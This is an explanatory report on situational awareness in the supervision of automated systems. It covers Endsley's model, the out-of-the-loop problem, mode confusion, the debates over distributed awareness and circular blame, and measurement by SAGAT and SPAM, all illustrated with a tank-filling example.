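# Situational awareness in the supervision of automated systems, and its role in safety

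## What situational awareness is, and why automation makes it hard to keep

Situational awareness is a person's up-to-date grasp of what is going on around them, what it means and what will happen next. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, use the term mostly for people in charge of something that keeps changing while they think, such as pilots, air traffic controllers, anaesthetists and power station operators. "Situation awareness", the form used in many papers, means the same thing. Accident investigators also use the term, usually when they conclude that a crew had lost situational awareness. Researchers still dispute whether that conclusion explains an accident or only redescribes it.

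Much automated machinery is now "cyber-physical", meaning that software reads sensors, works out what to do and moves valves, rudders or brakes. The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), by a working group of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such systems as engineered networks of interacting physical and computational components. Its examples include autonomous vehicles, smart energy systems, robots and medical devices. That definition does not mention people, but NIST's website lists human components alongside the digital, analogue and physical ones. The website's wording is better suited to this report because somebody usually has to watch the machinery and step in when it fails.

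That person's work is called supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reports on a workshop of nine specialists, who took the name from the way a manager deals with staff. The manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop by itself. It measures, acts and measures again, while the person sets targets and occasionally adjusts them. In a looser sense, the computer only condenses data for a display, or expands a command into detailed actions without checking the result. The two can look identical to the supervisor, who sees and acts through the computer in both cases.

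The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors what it does, intervenes when necessary and learns from the experience. A lift operator who presses "door open" to reverse an automatic door does a little of this. Sheridan and Hennessy accepted from the start that no supervisor of a larger system can be aware of every event at once. The practical questions are which events the supervisor needs to know about and whether he or she learns of them in time.

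### The three levels, and a filling tank

Mica Endsley, an American engineer, first formally defined the term in 1988, and her 1995 model is still the most cited. She defines situational awareness as perceiving the elements of the environment within a span of time and space, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their status into the near future. Sandom (2012), in *Do You Get The Picture?*, restates these as three levels for engineers who have to argue that a system is safe, and calls the operator's resulting awareness the "picture".

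Take an operator who supervises a tank. The tank is 70% full, its outlet is shut, and the level rises by 2 percentage points a minute. At 90% a safety device trips and stops the plant. Perception (Level 1) supplies the readings: 70%, rising, inlet valve in its usual mode. Comprehension (Level 2) is the understanding that the tank has 20 points of room left and that the plant will trip unless the filling stops. Projection (Level 3) turns this into time:

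time to trip = (90 − 70) / 2 = 10 minutes

Now suppose the inlet valve has changed mode and the inflow has doubled. The gauge still reads 70%, but the level is rising by 4 points a minute and the operator has only 5 minutes. If the change comes four minutes later instead, the tank is at 78% and the operator has 3 minutes left, rather than the 6 expected from the earlier projection. That projection was correct when the operator made it, but the change in inflow made it wrong. This is why awareness needs constant renewal, unlike most knowledge.

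Operators can make errors at any of the three levels, and different errors need different remedies. An operator who misreads the gauge as 60% believes that 30 points of room remain and, at the old rate, expects to have 15 minutes. A second operator reads everything correctly, including the label of the valve's new mode, but thinks the controller stops filling at 80% in that mode, and so sees no reason to act. A third reads the gauge and understands that the inflow has doubled, but still starts an eight-minute job across the room out of a habitual sense of how long the tank takes to fill. The plant trips in all three cases, and a log that recorded only the trip would not show which error caused it. A clearer gauge would have saved the first operator but not the second, who misunderstood the mode. The third needed a different aid, perhaps a display of the minutes remaining.

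The term came from military aviation. Some histories trace it to aircrews of the First World War. American fighter crews back from Korea and Vietnam reportedly thought good awareness decided air combat, where survival could depend on anticipating an opponent's next move a fraction of a second early. Designers of airliner displays were using the term by the early 1980s, when integrated screens began to replace separate dials. Human factors researchers adopted it widely in the 1990s and applied it to nuclear and process control rooms, ships' bridges, operating theatres and cars. What people needed to be aware of changed somewhat as the term spread. A fighter pilot mainly needs to understand what an opponent is doing, whereas a control-room operator needs to understand a process that software is already handling.

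### Awareness and its neighbours

Attention is a limited mental capacity, so giving more of it to one source of information leaves less for others. Awareness depends on attention, but an operator can look straight at a gauge and take nothing in. Workload is how much the task demands of a person. Awareness can suffer when workload is too high, because the operator has no time to look, or too low, because the operator's mind drifts.

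A mental model is lasting knowledge of how a system works. The tank operator's mental model includes the plant's 90% trip point and the effect of each valve mode, but not the tank's current level of 70%. The operator needs the model to make sense of that reading, but a person with an excellent model who has just walked into the room still has no awareness of the situation.

Decisions and performance come after awareness and do not always match it. An operator may know that five minutes remain and still gamble on finishing the batch. A colleague may not know that the inflow has doubled but drain the tank anyway, because the routine calls for draining on the hour. The outcome alone is therefore not enough to tell what either of them knew. Researchers also disagree about where awareness resides. Sandom contrasts those who place it in the operator's head with others who treat it as an observer's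 description of how person and environment interact.

### Out of the loop

A person who controls a process by hand keeps track of its state by acting, seeing the effect and correcting. When software does the controlling and the person only watches, they tend to notice failures later and take over more slowly. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is chiefly about process plants, gives the classic explanation of why it happens.

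Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks of operators as unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves them the tasks he cannot think how to automate. The result may be an arbitrary collection of jobs, of which the most important are monitoring the automation and taking over when something goes wrong. She finds that the automation has removed most of the ways operators could get what they need to do these two jobs.

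Taking over requires manual skill. Experienced process operators move a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones make the output swing around the target. These skills fade without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when, so a formerly skilled operator who has spent years monitoring may have only a beginner's skill when a failure occurs. If the process starts to swing, the operator cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or a clumsy adjustment. A plant that needs manual control probably already has something wrong with it, so the person who takes over ought to be more skilled and less busy than average.

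The knowledge needed for diagnosis has the same weakness. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the result. They do not retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would never have the chance to acquire.

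She also described what later writers would call situational awareness, which she called working storage. Operators keep in their heads the results of their earlier predictions and decisions about the process, rather than raw readings, and these results take time to build up. Operators of manual plants might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get the feel of what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once from an automatic controller has no time to do this and must act on minimal information. In the tank example, five minutes leaves little margin for a person who looks up when the alarm sounds, though it would be comfortable for someone who had been following the level all morning.

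Continuous watching is an unreliable solution to this because people are bad at it. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance going back to 1950 to support the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Plants have also required operators to keep a written log, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

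A good controller can also hide a developing fault. Suppose a tank springs a slow leak while a controller holds its level at 70%. The controller keeps opening the inlet valve to compensate, so the gauge stays at 70% until the valve is fully open and the level starts to fall. A person controlling the level by hand would have noticed that they had to keep opening the valve further. A supervisor sees a steady reading until the level falls, when most of the time for dealing with the leak has gone.

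Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anybody to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. She also recognized that an operator's awareness can't help when a failure develops within seconds and without warning, so the response has to be automatic. The argument for keeping operators aware applies to failures that are slow enough for a person to deal with but fast enough that starting late makes the outcome worse.

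The paper reports no experiment of its own. Its claims about vigilance and fading skill rest on published studies, but others have much weaker support, such as an anecdote about a plant whose operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. Some of the evidence she reviewed points the other way. In one set of simulator experiments, people did better with manual control when they had a single loop to handle, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit, so taking a person out of the loop can also free capacity for other work. The paper is best read as an account of mechanisms that leaves open the size of each effect.

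Later authors have mostly found the mechanisms still at work. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, examined three fields that depend heavily on technology and concluded that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. An irony in Bainbridge's sense is a solution that makes the problem bigger. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply this idea to the standard responses of their own profession, human factors engineering: training, procedures, design and more automation.

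### Knowing which mode the machine is in

An operator may have a good picture of the tank but a poor one of the controller. Most automation has several modes, or ways of behaving, and the same button or the same lack of a signal can mean different things in each. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, define mode awareness as the operator's knowledge and understanding of the system's current and future status and behaviour, given a particular mode. Their main example happened to Degani in his own car.

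A driver in slow traffic on a rainy night set the cruise control at 40 miles an hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control without switching it off, and drove at about 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten that the cruise control was on. He took his foot off the pedal, meaning to coast down the ramp and slow for the bend at the end. Just below 40, the cruise control took over again and the car surged forward. He lost control as it sped into the intersection, which was empty.

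Andre and Degani modelled the cruise control as a set of states and the transitions between them. If the system is on but no speed is set, the car slows down when the driver lifts their foot off the accelerator. If a speed is set and the driver is overriding it, lifting the foot makes the cruise control resume at the set speed. The switches sat in the same position in both states, and no indicator showed which one the car was in. Even a driver with a complete and accurate mental model of the system could have predicted what the car would do next only by remembering an action from ten miles earlier. More knowledge of how cruise control works would therefore not have helped Degani much on the ramp.

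Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, trace mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, failing to understand how the system behaves in it, and failing to predict the consequences of the next transition. These three failures closely match Endsley's levels, with the automation in place of the tank. They also point out that a complex machine has many components, each with its own modes, so its full status is a list of all the modes active at that moment. Five components with four modes each allow up to 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations, though a real design may rule out many of them.

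Designers add modes to give operators more ways to do the job. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argue that this flexibility also makes more work for the supervisor, who has to know more about the system to choose the right mode, and then has to keep track of which mode is active and what the automation is doing in it. Designers who add modes without supporting this extra work make new kinds of error possible.

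### Whose picture, and of what

People use "situational awareness" to mean at least three different things. The first is the operator's understanding of the process, for example that the tank is at 70% and rising. The second is the operator's understanding of the automation, for example that the valve is in fast-fill mode and will not stop by itself. The third is the values the machine's software stores about the process, its surroundings and its own condition.

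Machines face a similar problem, though "awareness" is a metaphor in their case. Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that a system able to help its supervisor and run partly on its own must contain a model of its own structure, logic and dynamics. A car's software must first determine where the car is. *Empowering cyberphysical systems of systems with intelligence* (Nousias, Piperigkos and colleagues, 2021), a survey of connected machines, reports that satellite positioning can be off by more than 10 metres among tall buildings or in tunnels, whereas automated driving requires an error below 1 metre. Motion sensors can fill the gaps, but their errors accumulate as the vehicle moves. If the software places the car on the kerb when it is on the road, or the reverse, the car may steer into someone.

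Operators usually learn the state of the process from the machine, so an error in the machine's data can mislead them. Suppose that the tank's level sensor sticks at 70% while the real level climbs to 86%. The software stores the wrong value and the display shows it. Even an attentive operator who knows which mode the valve is in, and how it behaves, believes that the tank has 20 percentage points of room when it has 4. A second gauge with its own sensor and wiring would expose the discrepancy. In 1983, Bainbridge passed on a similar suggestion that plants wire the displays of their main process information directly and use software-generated screens only for quantitative detail.

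## Theory: whether awareness belongs to a person or a system, and whether its loss can be a cause

In the earlier example, a stuck sensor shows the operator a tank level of 70% when the real level is 86%. Most people would say that the operator lacks awareness of the level. Some researchers would say that the plant lacks it, because the sensor, the software and the operator all have the same wrong value. Theories of situational awareness differ mainly over whether awareness belongs to a person or a system, and the choice of theory affects where an investigator looks after an accident. A more basic dispute is whether a loss of awareness, in either a person or a system, can cause anything.

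### How awareness forms in Endsley's model

*Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) makes awareness one stage in a model of how people make decisions as circumstances change. The critical limits on awareness are attention and working memory, the short-term store in which a person holds and combines a few pieces of information. An operator cannot attend to forty gauges at once, and after reading several has little working memory left to work out what they mean together.

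Goals help people direct their limited attention. An operator who wants to fill the tank without tripping the plant looks at the level gauge because it is relevant to that goal. Endsley calls this goal-driven processing. In data-driven processing, something conspicuous, such as a pump alarm, draws the operator's attention and may lead them to adopt a new goal. Operators need both, since they must notice alarms without letting every one distract them from filling the tank.

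Mental models help operators work within the limits of working memory. An experienced operator who sees a rising level and a valve in fast-fill mode recognises the combination and knows what will follow, while a beginner has to work it out. Expectation also saves effort, because people take in information more quickly when they expect it, but it can mislead them. An operator who expects the gauge to read 70% may glance at 76% and see 70%.

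*Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, an early paper, argues that crews achieve awareness through active attention and inference, so designers should count this effort as part of the crew's workload.

The model implies that awareness will fail in certain ways. The Society of Petroleum Engineers describes some of these failures, which Endsley calls "SA Demons". In attentional tunnelling, a person fixes on one set of information and shuts out the rest. In the requisite memory trap, a person forgets something vital because their working memory is overloaded. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* reproduces Endsley's fuller list of errors, which is organised by the three levels. At Level 1, the data may be missing or hard to detect, or the operator may fail to monitor them, misread them or forget them. At Level 2, the operator may have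 no suitable mental model, use the wrong one or rely too heavily on default values. At Level 3, the operator may again lack a good mental model or may project a current trend too far.

Two features of the model matter for the argument about causes. First, it treats awareness as a state of knowledge. Endsley called the process of reaching that state "situation assessment", in a passage quoted in Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness*. A researcher can therefore ask what a person knows at a given moment without first settling how they came to know it. Second, as noted earlier, the model separates awareness from the decisions and actions that follow it.

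To judge what an operator knows, a researcher must compare it with something, usually the true state of the process. In *State-of-Science*, a review of the competing theories, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues doubt that this comparison is simple. Experts group information into larger units, and the better they understand a situation, the less their knowledge need resemble a list of facts about it. An expert operator may think only "filling, plenty of time" and still control the tank well, but would score low if the researcher counted correct readings. Asking how many minutes remain would be fairer, so the objection applies more to the choice of questions than to comparing knowledge with the facts.

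### Expectation and search

Now suppose two people share the job. Tom's screen shows the tank level, and he has to stop the filling before the plant trips at 90%. Ruth looks after the feed line, and her screen shows the mode of the inlet valve. At 10:00 the tank is at 70% and has been rising by 2 percentage points a minute, so Tom expects to have ten minutes. He plans to stop the filling at 10:08 and turns to paperwork. Just then the controller switches the valve to fast fill, which doubles the inflow. Ruth sees the new mode and understands it, but assumes that Tom's screen shows it too and says nothing. The level rises by 4 points a minute and the plant trips at 10:05.

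In Endsley's model, the failure lies in Tom's knowledge. At Level 1, he did not know the valve mode, which his screen did not show, and he did not monitor the level. At Level 3, he expected a trend to continue when it had already ended. An engineer using this model might add the valve mode, or the minutes remaining, to Tom's screen.

Smith and Hancock offered a different account in 1995, now known as the perceptual cycle. As Stanton and colleagues describe it, information from the environment changes what a person knows, and that knowledge directs what they do and where they look. Through this activity they sample the environment and sometimes alter it, which gives them new information, and the cycle continues. In this account, awareness is the continuing process of creating knowledge, whereas in Endsley's it is the knowledge a person has at some moment.

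Tom's cycle had stalled because he expected a steady fill and so had no reason to look at the gauge, and without looking he learned nothing that could change his expectation. If he had glanced at it at 10:02, he would have seen 78% instead of the 74% he expected, with three minutes left to act. An engineer who follows this account would focus on whatever would have made Tom look, such as a routine check halfway through the filling or an alarm on the rate of rise.

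The cycle also makes the question of cause harder. Tom's expectations led him not to look, and those expectations came from what he had seen earlier. Stanton and colleagues warn that searching for an original cause in such a loop is often misleading. The loop has no starting point of its own, so an investigator who writes that Tom lost awareness at 10:00 has chosen one, perhaps for good reasons.

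The two accounts are closer than this contrast suggests. Endsley also wrote that people typically operate in a closed loop, and her model includes goals and expectation. The difference matters most for what a researcher should record. Asking Tom at 10:03 how much time was left would show that he was wrong, but the researcher would need a record of where he looked to show that he was wrong because he had stopped looking.

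### Two people and a controller

Ruth plays almost no part in either explanation of Tom's mistake, although a word from her would have prevented the trip. Endsley extended her model to teams by starting from each person's job. In the 1995 definition quoted by *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness* (2024), each team member has "a specific set of SA elements", which depends on that member's responsibilities. Tom was responsible for stopping the filling in time, so the inflow was one of his elements, even though the valve was Ruth's. He did not need to know everything she knew, such as the temperature of the feed pump.

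According to *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, researchers use "team awareness" for the combined awareness of all the members and "shared awareness" for the overlap between them. Ruth knew that the valve was in fast-fill mode. Tom knew the level at 10:00 and was responsible for the 90% limit. Their combined knowledge was enough to predict the trip, but the overlap did not include the change of mode. A researcher who only pooled what the two knew would conclude that the team was well informed, even though it was about to trip the plant. A researcher using Endsley's definition would avoid this mistake by checking whether each person had the awareness their own job required.

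Stanton, Salmon and others attribute awareness to the whole system, and call this distributed situational awareness. In 2006 they defined it as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system", where the knowledge may be in people or in devices. Researchers who use this approach record what people and equipment pass to each other during the work, calling these exchanges transactions. From this record they build a network of concepts and work out who had access to which knowledge, and when, without having to guess what anyone was thinking.

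In the control room, the controller stored the new mode, Ruth's screen displayed it and Ruth knew it, but nothing passed the information to Tom. On the distributed account, the system as a whole lost awareness, and the failure was the missing link to Tom. An engineer might fix this by connecting the controller to Tom's screen or by requiring Ruth to announce every change of mode.

This view leads to some odd language. Stanton and colleagues write that the automated systems of Air France 447, an airliner that crashed after ice blocked its airspeed probes, were "unaware" of the airspeed. Endsley objects to such wording in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015). She argues that displays and computers can be sources of awareness but are not aware of anything themselves. She adds that if awareness belongs to the system, it would seem to be enough that the information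 exists somewhere in it. The control room would count as fully aware at 10:04 by that standard.

Supporters of the distributed view would reply that information has to reach whoever needs it, and here it didn't. That is reasonable, but it relies on Tom needing to know the mode and not knowing it, which is also Endsley's point. The dispute therefore has little practical effect for a room with two people, since both sides would tell the engineer to get the mode to Tom. It matters more when dozens of people, computers and organisations are involved and nobody knows in advance whose knowledge to examine. Stanton and colleagues recommend choosing the model to suit the problem, and say that no single approach fits every case.

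### An undefined term and a circular explanation

These theories all assume that situational awareness is worth explaining. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* quotes Sarter and Woods's 1991 complaint that the term was everywhere but that "a commonly accepted definition is still missing". It also cites a review of more than 200 aviation mishaps in which Hartel, Smith and Prince found lack of awareness to be the leading causal factor. But if people used the term mostly by intuition, two reviewers could have read the same accident report and disagreed about whether lack of awareness was a causal factor.

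The complaint is weaker now. All fourteen reviews that Moens and colleagues examined referred to Endsley's three levels, so there is at least a common starting point. But they report that the field still has no universally accepted operational definition, one that specifies how to detect awareness. They suggest treating awareness as a broad construct whose content depends on the setting. They also quote the more sceptical view that it is "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities".

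*Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (Flach, 1995) accepts awareness as a useful label, even though the term is vague. Flach borrowed a distinction from the psychologist Benton Underwood between concepts that describe a phenomenon and concepts that name a causal agent. "The crew did not know which mode the autopilot was in" is a description, and an investigator can then look for the reason, perhaps in the design of the cockpit. But if the investigator treats awareness as an object inside the pilot and blames the crash on its absence, Flach wrote, awareness becomes "the cause of itself".

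It is circular to say that the crew erred because they had lost situational awareness, and that we know they had lost it because they erred. Someone who accepts both claims still knows only that the crew erred. This reasoning can also lead to false conclusions. If an operator knowingly risks tripping the plant to finish a batch, and the plant trips, an investigator who infers lost awareness from the trip will wrongly conclude that the operator did not know what was happening.

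Charles Billings went further in a keynote address to an early conference on the subject, protesting that awareness is a construct and constructs cannot cause anything. This seems too strong. A construct is a name that researchers give to something, and that thing may well have effects. Tom wrongly believed that he had until 10:10. If he had believed otherwise, he would probably have got up from his paperwork, so his false belief is a good candidate for a cause of the trip. Flach's argument is strongest against an investigator whose only evidence of such a belief is the accident it is supposed to explain.

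### Folk models

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, extended the criticism to other popular concepts in the field. They define a folk model as a commonsense explanation that professionals have adopted without proper testing, and they describe three signs of one. Their main example is complacency, the supposed tendency of people to trust automation too much and stop checking it.

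Such a model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. If Tom did not check the gauge for five minutes, calling him complacent adds no information about those five minutes. A folk model is also hard to falsify, because its users can fit it to any result. If Tom had checked the gauge at 10:02 and still let the plant trip, they could say he was complacent about what he saw. Finally, people apply the model to situations it was never meant for.

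Dekker and Hollnagel want researchers to pay less attention to uncertain, inferred states of mind and more to characteristics of performance. In the tank example, a researcher would record how often Tom looked at the level and how long he took to respond after the valve changed mode. These measures are worth recording, but they omit what the operator knew. Suppose Tom and the gambling operator each glance at the gauge once and trip the plant. Tom needed better information, while the gambler already had it and needed a different incentive or a rule against finishing the batch. A researcher who refused to ask what either of them knew would have trouble recommending the right remedy.

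### From description to blame

Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, is concerned more with how people use the concept after a fatal accident than with whether it is good science. He defines loss of awareness as the difference between what the operator knew then and what the investigator knows now. In hindsight, anyone can show that the operator was unaware of something. The investigator can pick out the few facts that turned out to matter, note that the operator didn't know them and call the gap a loss.

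This description is unfair, and it becomes blame when people add a duty. If professionals ought to maintain awareness, then a professional who lost it has failed in that duty, and the accident is the proof. Dekker imagines a doctor in the witness box whose patient has died. Counsel needs only two admissions from the doctor to make the case. The doctor agrees that accurate awareness is integral to the best treatment, because a leading journal says so, and admits not knowing that the patient had reacted to a combination of drugs eighteen years earlier in another state.

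In one of Dekker's real cases, investigators in the United States used loss of awareness to explain why a crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, an accident that killed 49 people. In another, a coroner found that the crew of an American jet had lost "situational awareness" when they bombed the wrong village in Afghanistan in 2007 and killed three British soldiers. In a third, a criminal case, the prosecution argued that an operator had lost awareness and had therefore been negligent in causing an accident that killed two people. According to Dekker, the phrase also appeared in 85% of the reports that the Australian transport safety bureau produced in 1996.

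These examples show that people in authority use the phrase to assign responsibility, but not that the phrase changes the result. A prosecutor who had never heard of it could still say that the defendant wasn't paying attention. Comparing similar cases with and without the phrase would help show whether it matters, but Dekker offers no such comparison. His argument is more an ethical warning to his colleagues than a finding about courts, and as a warning it doesn't depend on how many convictions the phrase has produced.

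Investigators often confuse whether Tom knew the valve's mode with whether he should have known it. The first is a question of fact, while the second depends on what his screen showed, what else he had to do and what Ruth usually told him. The phrase "loss of awareness" tends to merge the two, since "loss" suggests that he once knew the mode and let it slip. He never knew it, because nobody told him and nothing showed it to him.

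### The replies

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) defended the concepts of situational awareness, mental workload and trust in automation against the charge that they are folk models. They pointed to many experiments and argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, supplemented by computer models. They also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance and that claims about them can be shown to be false.

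The claim that awareness is distinct from performance matters most, because it lets researchers check whether the two go together. This is a sound answer to the charge that the concept cannot be tested. The size of the literature is less persuasive, because studies that infer awareness from errors and then use it to explain those errors are circular, however many there are. The relevant figure is how many studies measured awareness some other way.

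In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley replies that the critics have misread her model. She answers those who call it a fixed sequence by saying that it contains a feedback loop, in which people gather information, act on the environment and gather more. The 1995 text supports her on this point. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, agrees that the critics have misread the model, strongly endorses the concept's usefulness and again separates awareness from choice and action.

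Correcting the critics' reading of the model does not address Dekker's complaint, because he is worried about investigators, coroners and prosecutors, few of whom are likely to have read a human factors paper. They infer bad awareness from a bad outcome. Endsley's separation of awareness from performance rules out that inference, but it does not protect a pilot whose investigators make it anyway.

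*Situation Awareness: Context Matters!*, Flach's later commentary on Endsley, treats the dispute over whether awareness belongs to a person or a system as part of a longer-running one about mind and matter. In one tradition, the mind is separate from the world, and the question is how well the mind matches it. In the other, the two are parts of a single system through which people adapt to what a situation demands. This contrast explains why the two sides keep misunderstanding each other, but it does not show an investigator how to avoid circular reasoning about lost awareness.

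Supporters of distributed awareness answered Dekker in *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015). They accept most of his criticism but say it applies to awareness as a property of individuals. They propose that systems, rather than people, lose awareness. Their example is a collision at a level crossing in Kerang, Victoria, Australia, where a lorry ran into a passenger train and killed eleven people on board. The official investigation found no fault in the train, the road or the warning lights, and could not determine why the driver had failed to respond in time. Prosecutors charged him with failing to keep a proper lookout, and a jury acquitted him.

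The distributed analysis of Kerang identifies different factors. The driver had used the crossing once a week for seven years without meeting a train. Physical features at the site hid the approaching train. The organisations responsible had not passed on reports of earlier near misses, and a risk assessment tool had rated the crossing too low for an early upgrade to barriers. These findings are useful, partly because an inspector could have checked every one of them the day before the collision.

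The general argument in *Broken components versus broken systems* is weaker. It replaces Dekker's circle with the claim that the system loses awareness because awareness is an emergent property, one that arises from the interactions of the parts, and that it is emergent because nobody can reduce it to individual thinking. This defines where awareness is but does not identify the cause of any accident. Attributing the loss of awareness to the system may well be kinder to drivers, but an investigator who does so with no evidence except the collision reasons in the same circle as one who attributes it to the driver. The prosecutors at Kerang also did not need the word "awareness", which suggests that changing its definition will protect operators less than supporters of the change hope.

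### What it takes to break the circle

The circle breaks when somebody finds out what the operator knew without using the outcome to do so. Suppose that researchers run Tom's shift 100 times in a simulator with different operators. A minute after the valve changes mode, they stop the simulation and ask how many minutes remain before the trip. Then they let it continue. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

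| Answer about the time left | Plant tripped | No trip | Share that tripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| Right | 6 | 54 | 10% |

An investigator who inferred lost awareness from the trip would count 22 losses, one for each trip, and none among the other 78 runs. Lost awareness and trips would match perfectly, but only because the investigator had inferred one from the other. The independent question showed that six operators knew how long they had and tripped the plant anyway. Another 24 were wrong about it but did not trip the plant, so no accident investigator would have heard of them. The figures could also have contradicted the theory. If 22% of the operators had tripped the plant whether they answered correctly or not, this kind of awareness would have made no visible difference.

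Showing that lost awareness causes failures requires measuring awareness independently, but that is not enough. Experience may make operators better at both answering the question and controlling the tank, even if knowing the answer does not help them control it. In a stronger test, researchers would change what operators know, for instance by giving half of them a display of the valve's mode, and check whether the number of trips falls. They would still have to check that the display worked by informing operators and not just by making the job easier.

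Uses of the term differ widely in how well they meet the condition. Techniques such as SAGAT, in which researchers question people during a simulation, meet it if the researchers score the answers against the simulator's record and not against how the run ended. People's ratings of their own awareness after a task meet it only partly, because by then people usually know how the task went. Moens and colleagues separate these direct measures from indirect ones, in which researchers infer awareness from a process such as visual attention or from an outcome such as reaction time. A record of eye movements is independent of the outcome, but it shows only where a person looked, not what they understood. If researchers infer awareness from errors and then use it to explain those same errors, they do not meet the condition at all.

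Accident reports usually lack evidence of lost awareness that is independent of the accident, but some contain it. Suppose the control room's voice recorder picks up Tom telling Ruth at 10:03 that they have another seven minutes, when the tank is at 82% and they have two. The remark is evidence from before the trip that Tom held a false belief, and it would be equally good evidence if Ruth had corrected him and the plant had kept running.

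## How awareness is measured

To choose questions for an operator in the middle of a shift, researchers usually use goal-directed task analysis, which starts with the operator's goals and works out what he needs to know to achieve them. If they just asked Tom "Do you know what is going on?", he would confidently say yes, even at 10:03, two minutes before the trip. Asking him for every reading on his screen would mostly test his memory for numbers he doesn't need.

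Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, explain the method to people who test military equipment before it goes into service. Analysts interview experts who know the system and the operator's job. The analysts list the operator's goals, the decisions each goal requires and the information needed for each decision. They then sort that information by Endsley's levels into what the operator must perceive, how to combine it and what the operator must be able to predict.

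Tom's goal is to fill the tank without tripping the plant, and his main decision is when to stop the filling. He therefore needs to know the level and the valve mode, whether the tank is filling as planned, and how long it will take to reach 90%. One test question for each level could be:

- Level 1: What is the tank level now?
- Level 2: Is the tank filling at the planned rate, faster or slower?
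- Level 3: If nobody acts, in how many minutes will the plant trip?

The researcher also uses the analysis to decide which questions to leave out, such as one about the temperature of Ruth's feed pump, because a wrong answer to it would not be evidence that Tom lacked awareness.

The method is slow, and analysts have to repeat much of it for each new job. They also have to use judgement in choosing the questions, though the scoring that follows may be objective. Moens and colleagues note that the published instructions are mostly conceptual and leave the practical steps unclear, so two teams could study the same control room and write different questions.

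### Stopping the simulation

Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, in 1988. Researchers freeze a simulator at a moment the operator cannot predict and blank the screens. The operator answers questions about the situation at that moment, and then the simulation continues. The researchers compare the answers with what was happening in the simulation.

How researchers run the test affects the result. Moens and colleagues recommend giving operators three to five practice trials. After the first three minutes of a scenario, researchers should freeze the simulation at least two or three times, at random intervals of three to six minutes. Each freeze should last no more than two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions. If the freezes came at regular times, operators could memorise their gauge readings just before each one.

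Blanking the screens is also important. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) describes an experiment in which experienced drivers answered more questions correctly than novices after the screen went black. When the last image stayed on the screen, the difference disappeared. The novices could evidently work out the answers from the picture, but had not taken in or retained as much while driving. This raises the worry that SAGAT is really a memory test. However, one review examined by Moens and colleagues found no support for a relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory.

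Suppose researchers use SAGAT to compare two screens for Tom's job, with 20 operators on each. The old screen shows a trend line of the tank level but gives the valve mode in small print. The new screen has large digits and a clear mode label but no trend line. Two minutes after the valve switches to fast fill, the researchers freeze the simulation. The tank is at 78%, with three minutes left. The table gives invented numbers of correct answers.

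| Level | Question | Old screen (of 20) | New screen (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the tank level? | 14 | 19 |
| 1 | Which mode is the valve in? | 6 | 17 |
| 2 | Is the tank filling faster than planned? | 13 | 12 |
| 2 | Does this mode stop the filling by itself? | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | How many minutes remain before the trip? | 14 | 5 |
| 3 | What will the level be in two minutes? | 14 | 7 |
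| All | Six questions combined (of 120) | 72 | 72 |

The old and new screens have the same combined score, 72/120 (60%), but very different scores for perception and projection. Perception rises from 20/40 (50%) on the old screen to 36/40 (90%) on the new one, comprehension stays at 60%, and projection falls from 28/40 (70%) to 12/40 (30%). A manager who saw only the combined score would conclude that it did not matter which screen the plant bought, even though operators with the new one know more about the present and much less about how much time they have.

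Even the score for a single level of awareness can hide differences between questions. On the old screen, 14 operators knew the tank level but only 6 knew the valve mode, which averages to 50% for perception. An engineer who sees the results for each question can keep the trend line and add the mode label. Under the recommended protocol, researchers should therefore not combine scores across levels or across freezes.

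### Asking while the work continues

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the screens on. The researcher asks one question at a time, and the operator may delay answering until he has a moment. Almost anyone could eventually find the answer on the screens, so accuracy alone would be a poor measure of awareness, and the researcher also records how long the answer takes. An operator who already knows the answer should reply at once, and one who knows where to find it should need only a little longer.

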